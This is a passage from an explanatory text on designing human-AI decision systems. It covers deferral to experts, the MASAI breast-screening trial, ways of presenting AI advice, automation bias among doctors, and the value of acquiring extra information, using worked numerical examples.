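Training also takes experts' time, because the usual methods need every expert to answer every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert about each case and concentrates on cases where the remaining candidate rules disagree. It matched the usual accuracy with less than 40% of the queries. For five experts and 2,000 cases, that would mean fewer than 4,000 answers instead of 10,000. The method reduces queries only during training and does not limit how many cases the finished system sends to each expert.

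### When each party has part of the answer

Pugnana and colleagues, whose two-fact example showed how much deferral can waste, propose a remedy called learning to ask. It trains a second model that takes the expert's input along with the original data. When the system decides that a case is worth the expert's time, the expert supplies an observation, an opinion or a written report, and the second model gives the answer. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the second model copies the expert's answer. In Pugnana and colleagues' experiments, learning to ask did better than deferral when experts supplied more than their own answer.

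Learning to ask also lets a second model settle the cases that deferral would leave to the expert. An organisation that adopted deferral to satisfy a rule against automated decisions could therefore break that rule by switching to learning to ask. It could instead show the second model's output to the expert as a recommendation, but then the result would depend on how she uses it.

### Experts who change during the day

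Most deferral methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If the specificity of the eye clinic's expert fell by the same 11 points, from 95% to 84%, she should see patients whose probability of disease is between 3.9% and 34.8%, instead of between 2.8% and 38.5%.

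Mou and colleagues make the deferral rule depend on time as well as on the case. Their system tracks the expert's accuracy on recent deferred cases and sends her fewer when it drops. It beat ordinary learning to defer at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. All three tests used simulated experts, although some were based on the accuracy of real people who had labelled images.

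The system also needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right. A content moderator's decision might get a second check within the hour, whereas a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Mou and colleagues also tested late, wrong and missing feedback, but a hospital might do better to check its own records by time of day and schedule more breaks. Without those steps, cases withheld from a tired expert go to the system, whether or not it is good at them.

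### Human bias and lopsided queues

Deferring a case can also expose the applicant to the expert's prejudices. An underwriter may, for example, be unfairly strict with people who have recently moved to the country. Mou and colleagues note that the original work on learning to defer, by Madras and colleagues in 2018, found that allowing for an expert's biases can make the combined decisions both fairer and more accurate than a fixed reject rule does. The system learns where the expert tends to be wrong and defers fewer of those cases. This works only if the right answers in the training data do not come from experts with the same biases. Otherwise, the underwriter's biased decisions would be counted as correct.

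The cases a system defers can also make an expert worse at the job. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, but when the methods deferred a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In another test, the researchers made one of two kinds of galaxy rare in the training data, and its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods.

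They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxies each. People whose queue consisted mostly of one kind classified that kind less accurately than people with a balanced queue, whichever kind it was. A follow-up analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, found that the most likely explanation is that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. The participants were not professional astronomers, and a radiologist who sees the same mix every day may learn what to expect.

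Sending experts a large share of the rare cases isn't necessarily a fault, since in screening the rare cases are the patients with the disease. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people felt more capable and more satisfied with cases an AI had deferred to them than with randomly chosen ones. If wrong expectations are the problem, a designer could tell experts roughly how common each answer is in their queue. The MASAI researchers did something similar in their Swedish breast-screening trial.

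### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

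The AI system, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but they turned on the marks only after looking at the images without them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was in each risk group, so that the radiologists would raise fewer false alarms about low-risk images and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

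*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier studies with the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The trial's boundary at 10 did not come from a calculation of losses. The software's makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of images in each score group, but only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial. This reduced the radiologists' work, but an equal error in the other direction would have given them thousands of extra images. When the software could not process a woman's images, the usual two readers examined them.

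| Result | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
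| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI, mostly as a direct result of the rule. They made 53,043 first readings but only 3,800 second readings, plus two more for each of the 2,023 cases that went to a meeting of two radiologists.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that this rate was at most 20% higher with AI-supported screening than with usual screening. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but cannot establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to show superiority.

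The higher sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not increase detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early cancer for which unnecessary treatment is a particular worry. Of the 21 extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, 12 were high-grade and 9 intermediate.

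The trial also doesn't show which part of the arrangement helped. The women in the AI group had a different number of readers, and those readers also saw risk scores and marks on the images. The marks could have done more than the division of cases to help find the extra cancers, so a hospital that copied only the division might not find them.

The results also come from one region, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of the 16 radiologists had long experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read images alone. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. A region with less experienced radiologists may not get the same results from a single reader.

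### Screening without a reader

At least one radiologist read every woman's images in MASAI, so the trial did not test what would happen if AI cleared or recalled women by itself. In the earlier studies, 10% to 13% of the cancers found at screening had scores below 10. If the same was true in MASAI, a system that cleared everyone in the low-risk group (scores below 10) without a radiologist would have missed roughly 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group. A lower cut-off would miss fewer cancers but save less work.

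The problem with automatic recall is that it would have brought back about 400 more women for tests, on top of the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled. The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of images, which came from 655 women. Under the trial's instructions, radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, provides more direct evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists in that trial (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But the trial compared different readings of the same women's images, and radiologists also read every image. The AI cleared no woman by itself, and a meeting of radiologists still reviewed the images it flagged. To find out whether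 screening is safe without a human reader, researchers would have to let AI clear some women by itself and then count their interval cancers over the next two years.

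## Designing what the expert is shown

When an expert makes the final decision, the designer has to choose what the system shows the expert and when. The same expert using the same model can reach different decisions depending on whether the screen suggests an action before she has made up her mind or stays blank until then.

### Five forms of advice

The table gives invented examples for one eye clinic patient with a 15% probability of disease. With the clinic's original losses, referral is better than discharge when the probability of disease is above 9.1%.

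| Form | What the doctor sees | What she has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended action | "Refer" | Judge whether she knows something that outweighs the advice | She follows it when it is wrong or ignores it when it is right |
| A probability | "15% chance of disease" | Combine it with her own evidence and apply a threshold | 15% sounds low, so she discharges the patient |
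| A short set of options | "Refer, or photograph again in three months" | Choose between the options | The best action is missing from the set |
| Evidence without a verdict | "For disease: a new dark spot. Against: normal vision" | Weigh the evidence herself | It takes time, and the system may select the evidence badly |
| A check afterwards | Nothing until she chooses "discharge", then a warning | Decide alone, then reconsider | She dismisses the warning or gives up a correct decision |

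A single recommendation is the quickest to read, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. The system would display "Refer" for a patient at 10% risk and for one at 90%, even though a reassuring eye test might justify discharging the first but not the second.

A probability keeps that information, but the doctor has to know the threshold for referral. Printing "refer above 9.1%" beside it would help, although it would also turn the prediction into a recommendation. The doctor also has to combine the probability with her own evidence, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did badly.

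Showing the expert evidence without a conclusion requires the most work from her, so it suits planning a treatment better than responding to an emergency. The system still influences her by choosing which evidence to list, and a one-sided list can steer her towards a particular answer.

### Restricting the expert to a few options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, describe a system that narrows a person's choice without making it. It is meant for tasks with a series of decisions, and it repeats these steps each time:

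1. An AI agent, trained in advance, gives every available action a score.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random amount to every score except the best.
4. It keeps the best action and any other whose score is now within a margin ε of the best.
5. The person has to choose one of the actions that remain.

Suppose five actions have rescaled scores of 1, 0.93, 0.86, 0.40 and 0. If we ignore the random amounts, a margin of 0.1 leaves two actions and a margin of 0.2 leaves three. A margin of 0 leaves only the highest-scoring action, so the AI in effect decides. A margin of 1 lets the person choose any of the five.

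The designer finds the best margin by experiment. Because of the random amounts, a small change in ε changes the average result only slightly, so the designer doesn't need to test every value. The search splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It discards any part whose results are well below the best, splits what remains and tests again with more trials. Because the range includes both extremes, the best margin cannot do worse on average than the AI alone or the person alone. Finding it can take many trials, though. In one demonstration the search was allowed up to 30,000 games, and no hospital could experiment on patients at that scale.

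For the human study, Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online to play ten games each. A wildfire spread across a 10 × 10 grid, and at every step the player chose one burning square to put out. The system faded the squares the player was not allowed to choose. Each square that caught fire lowered the player's score. With the best margin, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people playing unaided and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone.

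The 2.31% gain is the more useful figure for an organisation that could automate the task, and it might be too small to justify paying for the person's time. The study also covered only one toy game. Its players had to choose from the set, so the study doesn't show whether people would still beat the AI if they could override the set. A doctor who notices something the system has missed needs a way to do that, and the EU AI Act will require one in high-risk systems.

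Another design gives the expert a list of suggestions they are free to ignore, but this can backfire. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no help. The others saw either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

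When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was correct. When they were shown a single diagnosis and it was wrong, they followed it 25% to 31% of the time. The wrong diagnoses did not occur in exactly the same cases in both formats, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, designers should not assume that showing alternatives makes experts more critical of the top diagnosis.

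### Checking a decision after the expert makes it

A system can also show nothing until somebody has decided. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) describes one that mediates between a fallible decision-maker, such as a junior clinician, and a senior expert whose time is expensive. After the junior clinician makes a diagnosis, the system can accept it, replace it with its own or ask the senior expert to decide.

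The simplest version chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. A wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, and the researchers assume that the senior expert is always right. With three possible diagnoses, their experiments put the cost of replacing a decision at 0.1 and the cost of calling the expert at 0.6:

accept: 1 − P(junior's diagnosis is right)

replace: 1 − P(system's diagnosis is right) + 0.1

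call the senior expert: 0.6

The next table applies these formulas to invented patients who may be cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia.

| System's probabilities (normal, impaired, at risk) | Junior's diagnosis | Accept | Replace | Call expert | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 25%, 5% | Normal | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Accept |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | Impaired | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Replace |
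| 45%, 35%, 20% | Impaired | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Call expert |

This rule has a weakness if the system is still learning, because the system learns the right answer only when it calls the expert. If it is confident but wrong about some kind of patient, it never calls, so it repeats the mistake. Jarrett and colleagues therefore lower the penalty for calling whenever the system would learn a lot from the answer. The system calls often at first, then less as its model improves. In simulations with data on Alzheimer's disease, the simple rule wrongly accepted an average of 305 diagnoses out of 2,000, while the improved rule wrongly accepted 90.

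No clinicians took part in these experiments. The researchers simulated the junior clinician by changing correct answers at random, but real people make systematic mistakes and may resent a correction or learn from it. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which the eye clinic could not accept.

When the system replaces a person's diagnosis, it makes the decision itself, so any law that reserves that decision for a person still applies. Some of the paper's examples are milder, such as product inspection, where the system recommends that a junior employee inspect the batch again.

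### When disagreeing with the system is costly

A recommendation can change an expert's behaviour even if it tells her nothing new. A doctor who discharges a patient against the system's advice may have to explain herself to an investigator if the patient turns out to be ill, but nobody will ask her to justify referring a healthy patient on the system's advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this by adding a personal loss, Δ, to any mistake that the expert makes against a recommendation. Suppose the eye clinic's system recommends referral, and the doctor would feel a missed disease twice as keenly after rejecting that advice, so that Δ adds 100 to the usual loss of 100. Her threshold for referral falls from 9.1% to about 4.8%:

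p > 10/(10 + 100 + 100)

Here p is the doctor's own estimate after she has taken the recommendation into account. If her estimate for a patient is 7%, the clinic's expected loss is 7 for discharge and 9.3 for referral. But her own expected loss for discharge is 14, so she refers the patient.

The distortion can also lead to too few referrals. If a manager queries every needless referral made against a recommendation to discharge, and each query adds 10 to the doctor's loss, her threshold for referral after that recommendation rises to 20/120, or 16.7%. She will then discharge some patients whom she believes she should refer.

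McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as experts' personal loss from rejecting a recommendation grows, they follow recommendations at least as often and the organisation's expected loss never falls. In some situations, any recommendation is worse than none. They also show that, under certain technical assumptions and for small personal losses, the system should less often give the recommendation that brings this loss when rejected. The clinic would therefore set a somewhat higher probability threshold for recommending referral than if doctors felt free to disagree.

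An organisation may find it simpler to reduce the personal loss an expert risks by overriding the system. It could audit agreements as often as overrides, and judge a doctor on what she knew at the time instead of on whether she followed the system's advice. A designer can learn how large the problem is by asking experts what happened the last time an override went badly.

### How a less accurate adviser can produce better decisions

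The best advice also depends on which cases the expert would have decided correctly without it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* analyses this using "potential decisions", meaning what the expert would decide on a case under each possible output. In its hiring example, the paper assumes that a recommendation never pushes a manager in the opposite direction. On each case, she then either complies with the recommendation or does what she would have done with no recommendation on the screen:

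total loss = loss from the recommendations she follows + loss from her own decisions on all other cases

A wrong recommendation therefore does no harm on a case where she would ignore it. The system needs to be right where she complies.

Suppose a plant has 100 pumps. An engineer can see which ones are leaking, while a system can measure only how much they vibrate. Every leaking pump needs repair, so she repairs them all, whatever the system recommends. She cannot tell which of the dry pumps need repair, so she follows the system's recommendation for those.

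| Vibration | Leaking pumps, all needing repair | Dry pumps needing repair | Dry pumps not needing repair | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 18 | 2 | Repair | Repair |
| Medium | 25 | 3 | 12 | Repair | Leave |
| Low | 5 | 1 | 24 | Leave | Leave |

Adviser A is right about 80 pumps and adviser B about 64, but the engineer makes more correct decisions with B (94) than with A (85). The advisers differ only on pumps with medium vibration, most of which need repair because they are leaking. She would have repaired the leaking ones anyway, so A's advice there affects only the 15 dry pumps, and it is wrong about 12 of them. Without any advice, she would leave every dry pump alone and be right about 78 pumps.

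B is better only while the engineer keeps using her own observations. If she followed every recommendation, she would be right about 80 pumps with A and 64 with B. A new engineer who trusts the recommendations could therefore do worse with B than with A, even though B suited her predecessor.

The hiring paper tested the same idea on 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 fictitious applicants. Participants knew the job each applicant wanted, while the system's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good.

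| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The most accurate recommendations the system could make alone | 76.2% |
| Recommendations designed for the non-engineering applicants only | 81.6% |

No system working alone could have exceeded 76%, so people who received the complementary advice beat both the system and unaided people. But the participants were not professional recruiters, and they could see a chart of which combinations of job and personality were good. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 misunderstood something about how their system worked. The results were stronger among those who did not, so designers who use complementary advice should explain its purpose to experts.

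A real organisation does not start with such a chart, and records of unaided decisions don't show when experts would comply with advice. The paper's fallback is to find the cases where experts have tended to make mistakes and recommend a different action there. This assumes that people comply more readily when they are likely to be wrong. A pilot that varies the advice at random would test this assumption directly.

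### Automation bias and under-use among doctors

Training does not make doctors immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

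Doctors given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given correct suggestions scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions. Because no group worked without suggestions, the trial measures the harm from bad advice compared with good advice, and it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without the system.

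Experts can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access to it missed most of the possible improvement.

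The same people can rely on an AI system too much in some cases and too little in others. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer only 64% of the time.

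Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Hospitals would be unlikely to keep a product with so many errors, so the experiment is better evidence of how much wrong suggestions can mislead people than of how often this happens in practice.

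The harm in practice also depends on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's answer was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist's result met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. If each such error had a loss of 100, the average loss from them across all observations would be about 0.2.

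Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring than evidence from planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients on their way to a specialist. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, though the result would look the same if they had mostly ignored it.

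### Testing the usual remedies

Designers often add explanations, hoping to help experts notice bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the harm.

Sources can even make the problem worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% if they didn't. But when doctors were right and the system was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the system, compared with 2 of 25 where none did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, and the numbers are small, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

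In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format.

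The most promising explanations are probably those an expert can check for herself. For example, if the system tells a doctor that there is a dark spot in the upper left corner of a photograph, she can look for it. A reference to a respectable journal may only make the advice look more credible, unless she has time to read the article.

Asking experts for their own view before showing them the AI's advice doesn't prevent automation bias. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had all answered before they saw the advice. So had the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across an important 25% cut-off. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the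 resulting errors larger.

Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so asking first may still reduce the problem. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors who used AI as either a first or a second opinion did better than those who used conventional resources, but they did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

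Recording the expert's first answer also shows what she decided before she saw the advice, so the designer can find out where she follows the advice and whether changing her answer helps. But it takes extra time on every case, and an expert who knows that advice is coming may not think hard about her first answer.

Showing advice selectively has some experimental support. In the hiring experiment, the most accurate system normally gave advice on all five personality types. Withholding its advice on two of them raised the share of correct decisions from 76.2% to 78.8%. Withholding the complementary advice on the same two types did not help. The share of correct decisions was 81.6% with full advice and 80.1% with partial advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

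McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that withholding a recommendation can help because the expert can then use her own knowledge without the extra loss from disagreeing with the system. This is most likely to be worthwhile when the system is unsure, because uncertain AI predictions reduced the radiologists' accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The designer should still explain what a blank means. Otherwise, a doctor in the eye clinic might assume the photograph is normal when the patient is close to the threshold.

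The system can instead show all its advice and warn the expert about the doubtful parts. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each suggestion. Three language models from different families rated each suggestion, and the system averaged their ratings.

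The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect. Language models can make the same mistake, and then the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

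## Specifying data acquisition as an action

If a photograph is blurred or a payslip is missing, the system and the expert may both lack the information to decide reliably, and the best next action may be to gather more data. Data acquisition is an action like any other, so the designer has to give it a cost and limits.

### Five ways to obtain information

| Kind | Example | Main cost | How it can mislead |
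|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | A bank texts a cardholder about a payment | The person's attention and the wait for a reply | The person misremembers or lies |
| Repeat a measurement | A clinic photographs an eye again | A few minutes | A cataract blurs both photographs |
| Order a test | A clinic scans the retina | Money, travel and discomfort | The test gives a false alarm or misses the disease |
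| Fetch a record | A lender requests bank statements | Privacy | The record is out of date or belongs to someone else |
| Wait and look again | A clinic books another photograph in three months | Harm in the meantime | The disease has not visibly changed yet |

Asking the person is often the cheapest way to gather more data, but answers can be wrong, just as test results can. *MedDialBench* (2026) reports on 7,225 conversations in which five language models tried to diagnose simulated patients. Patients who made things up lowered accuracy 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as patients who held things back. One language model played all the patients, and the conversations included no physical examinations or laboratory tests, so real patients might have a different effect. Still, a designer could require a record to back up any answer that would decide a case by itself.

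### Value of information

The value of information is the lowest expected loss now, minus the average lowest expected loss once the result is known:

value = min over a of E[L(a)] − sum over results r of P(r) × min over a of E[L(a) | r]

Here a is an action and L(a) is its loss. The information is worth acquiring if its value exceeds its cost. Its value is zero if every possible result would lead to the same action.

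Suppose the invented eye clinic can also scan a patient's retina. The scan costs 1 and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent of the expert's. The other costs stay the same: 100 for a missed disease, 10 for a needless referral, and 2.5 + 9.5p for deferring to the expert, which includes her fee and her mistakes.

For a patient with a 5% probability of disease, discharge has an expected loss of 5, referral 9.5 and deferral 2.975, so without a scan the clinic should defer. Among 1,000 such patients, the scan is positive for 40 of the 50 who have the disease and 95 of the 950 who don't. The next table shows the clinic's situation after each result.

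| Result | Share of patients | Probability of disease | Discharge | Refer | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13.5% | 29.6% | 29.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Negative | 86.5% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 9.9 | 2.6 |

The best plan is to defer the positives and discharge the negatives. Its average loss is 1.7175 before the cost of the scan, so the value of the scan is:

2.975 − 1.7175 = 1.2575, or about 1.26

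The clinic's total expected loss, including 1 for the scan, is 2.7175, slightly lower than the 2.975 from asking the expert immediately.

The scan is worth much more if no expert is available. Without the scan, the best action is to discharge, with an average loss of 5. With it, the clinic refers the positives and discharges the negatives, which lowers the average loss to 1.95, so the scan is worth 3.05. A designer who valued the scan before adding the expert to the action space would get more than twice the correct value.

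For a patient at 1% risk, the expert has the opposite effect and makes the scan more valuable. If she isn't available, the scan is worth nothing, because even a positive result raises the risk only to 7.5%, below the 9.1% threshold for referral. Her availability raises the scan's value to about 0.46, which is less than it costs, so the clinic should discharge the patient without it. Because the scan's value depends on whether the expert is available, the designer has to choose the actions together. Repeating the calculation for every probability gives the clinic's full plan.

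| Probability of disease | First action | After a positive scan | After a negative scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8% | Discharge | | |
| 1.8% to 6.3% | Scan | Ask the expert | Discharge |
| 6.3% to 16.9% | Ask the expert | | |
| 16.9% to 62.8% | Scan | Refer | Ask the expert |
| Above 62.8% | Refer | | |

Before the clinic had a scanner, the expert saw every patient whose risk was between 2.8% and 38.5%. With the scanner, she sees unscanned patients only if their risk is in the middle band, where a scan is worth less than it costs. Of the clinic's 1,000 patients, the 200 at 21% risk are scanned first. About 49 of them then go straight to hospital, and the expert reviews the other 151. The clinic's total loss falls from 1,699 to about 1,614, which includes 200 for the scans.

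These figures hold only if the scan and the expert make mistakes independently. If harmless scars confuse both, so that the scan wrongly flags every healthy patient the expert would refer, she would refer half of the healthy patients with positive scans instead of 5%. For a patient at 5%, scanning first and sending her the positives would have an expected loss of about 3.15, which is worse than asking her at once. Referring the positives straight to hospital would be the best plan, with an expected loss of 2.95, so the scan would barely reduce the expected loss. A pilot should therefore compare the errors of the scan and the expert on the same patients.

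Waiting suits low-risk patients best because its expected loss, unlike a test fee, grows with the patient's risk. In the earlier standard-gamble example, the expert assigned a loss of 20 to a three-month delay in treatment. For a patient at 5% risk, waiting three months for another photograph therefore has an expected loss of at most 1. At 21%, the expected loss is about 4, but a result as informative as the scan's would be worth only 1.42.

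### Buying information in sequence

In active feature acquisition, a program starts with a few facts about a case and acquires others one at a time. Each result affects what it acquires next, and it stops when nothing left is worth acquiring. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) puts these choices in a controller separate from the diagnostic model. At each step, the controller either requests one more kind of evidence or commits to a diagnosis. The diagnostic model never changes, so this arrangement could suit an organisation that has bought a model and cannot retrain it.

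Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computation. Each yes-or-no test can be positive, negative or not yet done, so ten tests produce 59,049 possible situations and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. A common shortcut is to look only one step ahead. At each step, the system acquires the item whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and it stops when no item is worth its cost.

A system that looks only one step ahead can fail when facts are useful only in combination. Suppose a bank is suspicious of a card payment. The payment is genuine if the shop and the customer's phone are in the same city, and fraudulent if they are not. There are two possible cities, all four combinations are equally likely, and a wrong decision loses the bank 10. The bank can buy each location for 1. Either location alone leaves the chance of fraud at 50% and the expected loss at 5, so a system that looks one step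 ahead buys neither. Buying both would cost 2 and show whether the payment is fraudulent. The designer can correct this by listing "get both locations" as a single action.

The order of the tests also affects the cost. Suppose a pump has exactly one of three faults, and an engineer checks for them one by one until she finds it.

| Fault | Probability | Cost of checking | Probability ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
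| Worn bearing | 50% | 6 | 0.08 |
| Blocked filter | 30% | 2 | 0.15 |
| Loose bolt | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |

If she starts with the most likely fault and works down the table, the average cost is 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.2. The cheapest order goes from the highest ratio in the last column to the lowest, and its average cost is 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.6.

*Pandora's Regret* (2026) uses searches of this kind to compare forecasting models. A model's score is the cost of the search that its probabilities would lead to. Two models that rank the right fault first equally often can therefore score differently if, when their first guess is wrong, one usually ranks the right fault second and the other ranks it last. The simulation assumes that only one answer can be true and that every test is perfectly reliable, which is more realistic for diagnosing pumps than for diagnosing patients.

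A designer should also check that a flexible sequence works better than a simple one. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) compares its method with three simple alternatives: seeing all the evidence at once, ordering a fixed set of tests, and choosing tests at random. A designer can run the same comparison. A fixed set is easier to staff and explain, so it is the sensible choice unless the flexible sequence saves a worthwhile amount or prevents errors.

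### Choosing the expert and the information together

Different experts benefit from different information. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, use the term "learning to defer with advice" for choosing both an expert and the information to give it. They illustrate it with a bank that can send a suspicious payment to a model specialising in transactions or to one specialising in account security. The bank can also buy the account's recent history or a report on the customer's device. The next table adds invented error rates to their scenario, with a loss of 10 for a mistake and a fee of 0.5 for either the history or the report.

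| Who decides | No extra information | Account history | Device report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction model | 20% wrong, total 2.0 | 12% wrong, total 1.7 | 18% wrong, total 2.3 |
| Security model | 25% wrong, total 2.5 | 24% wrong, total 2.9 | 8% wrong, total 1.3 |

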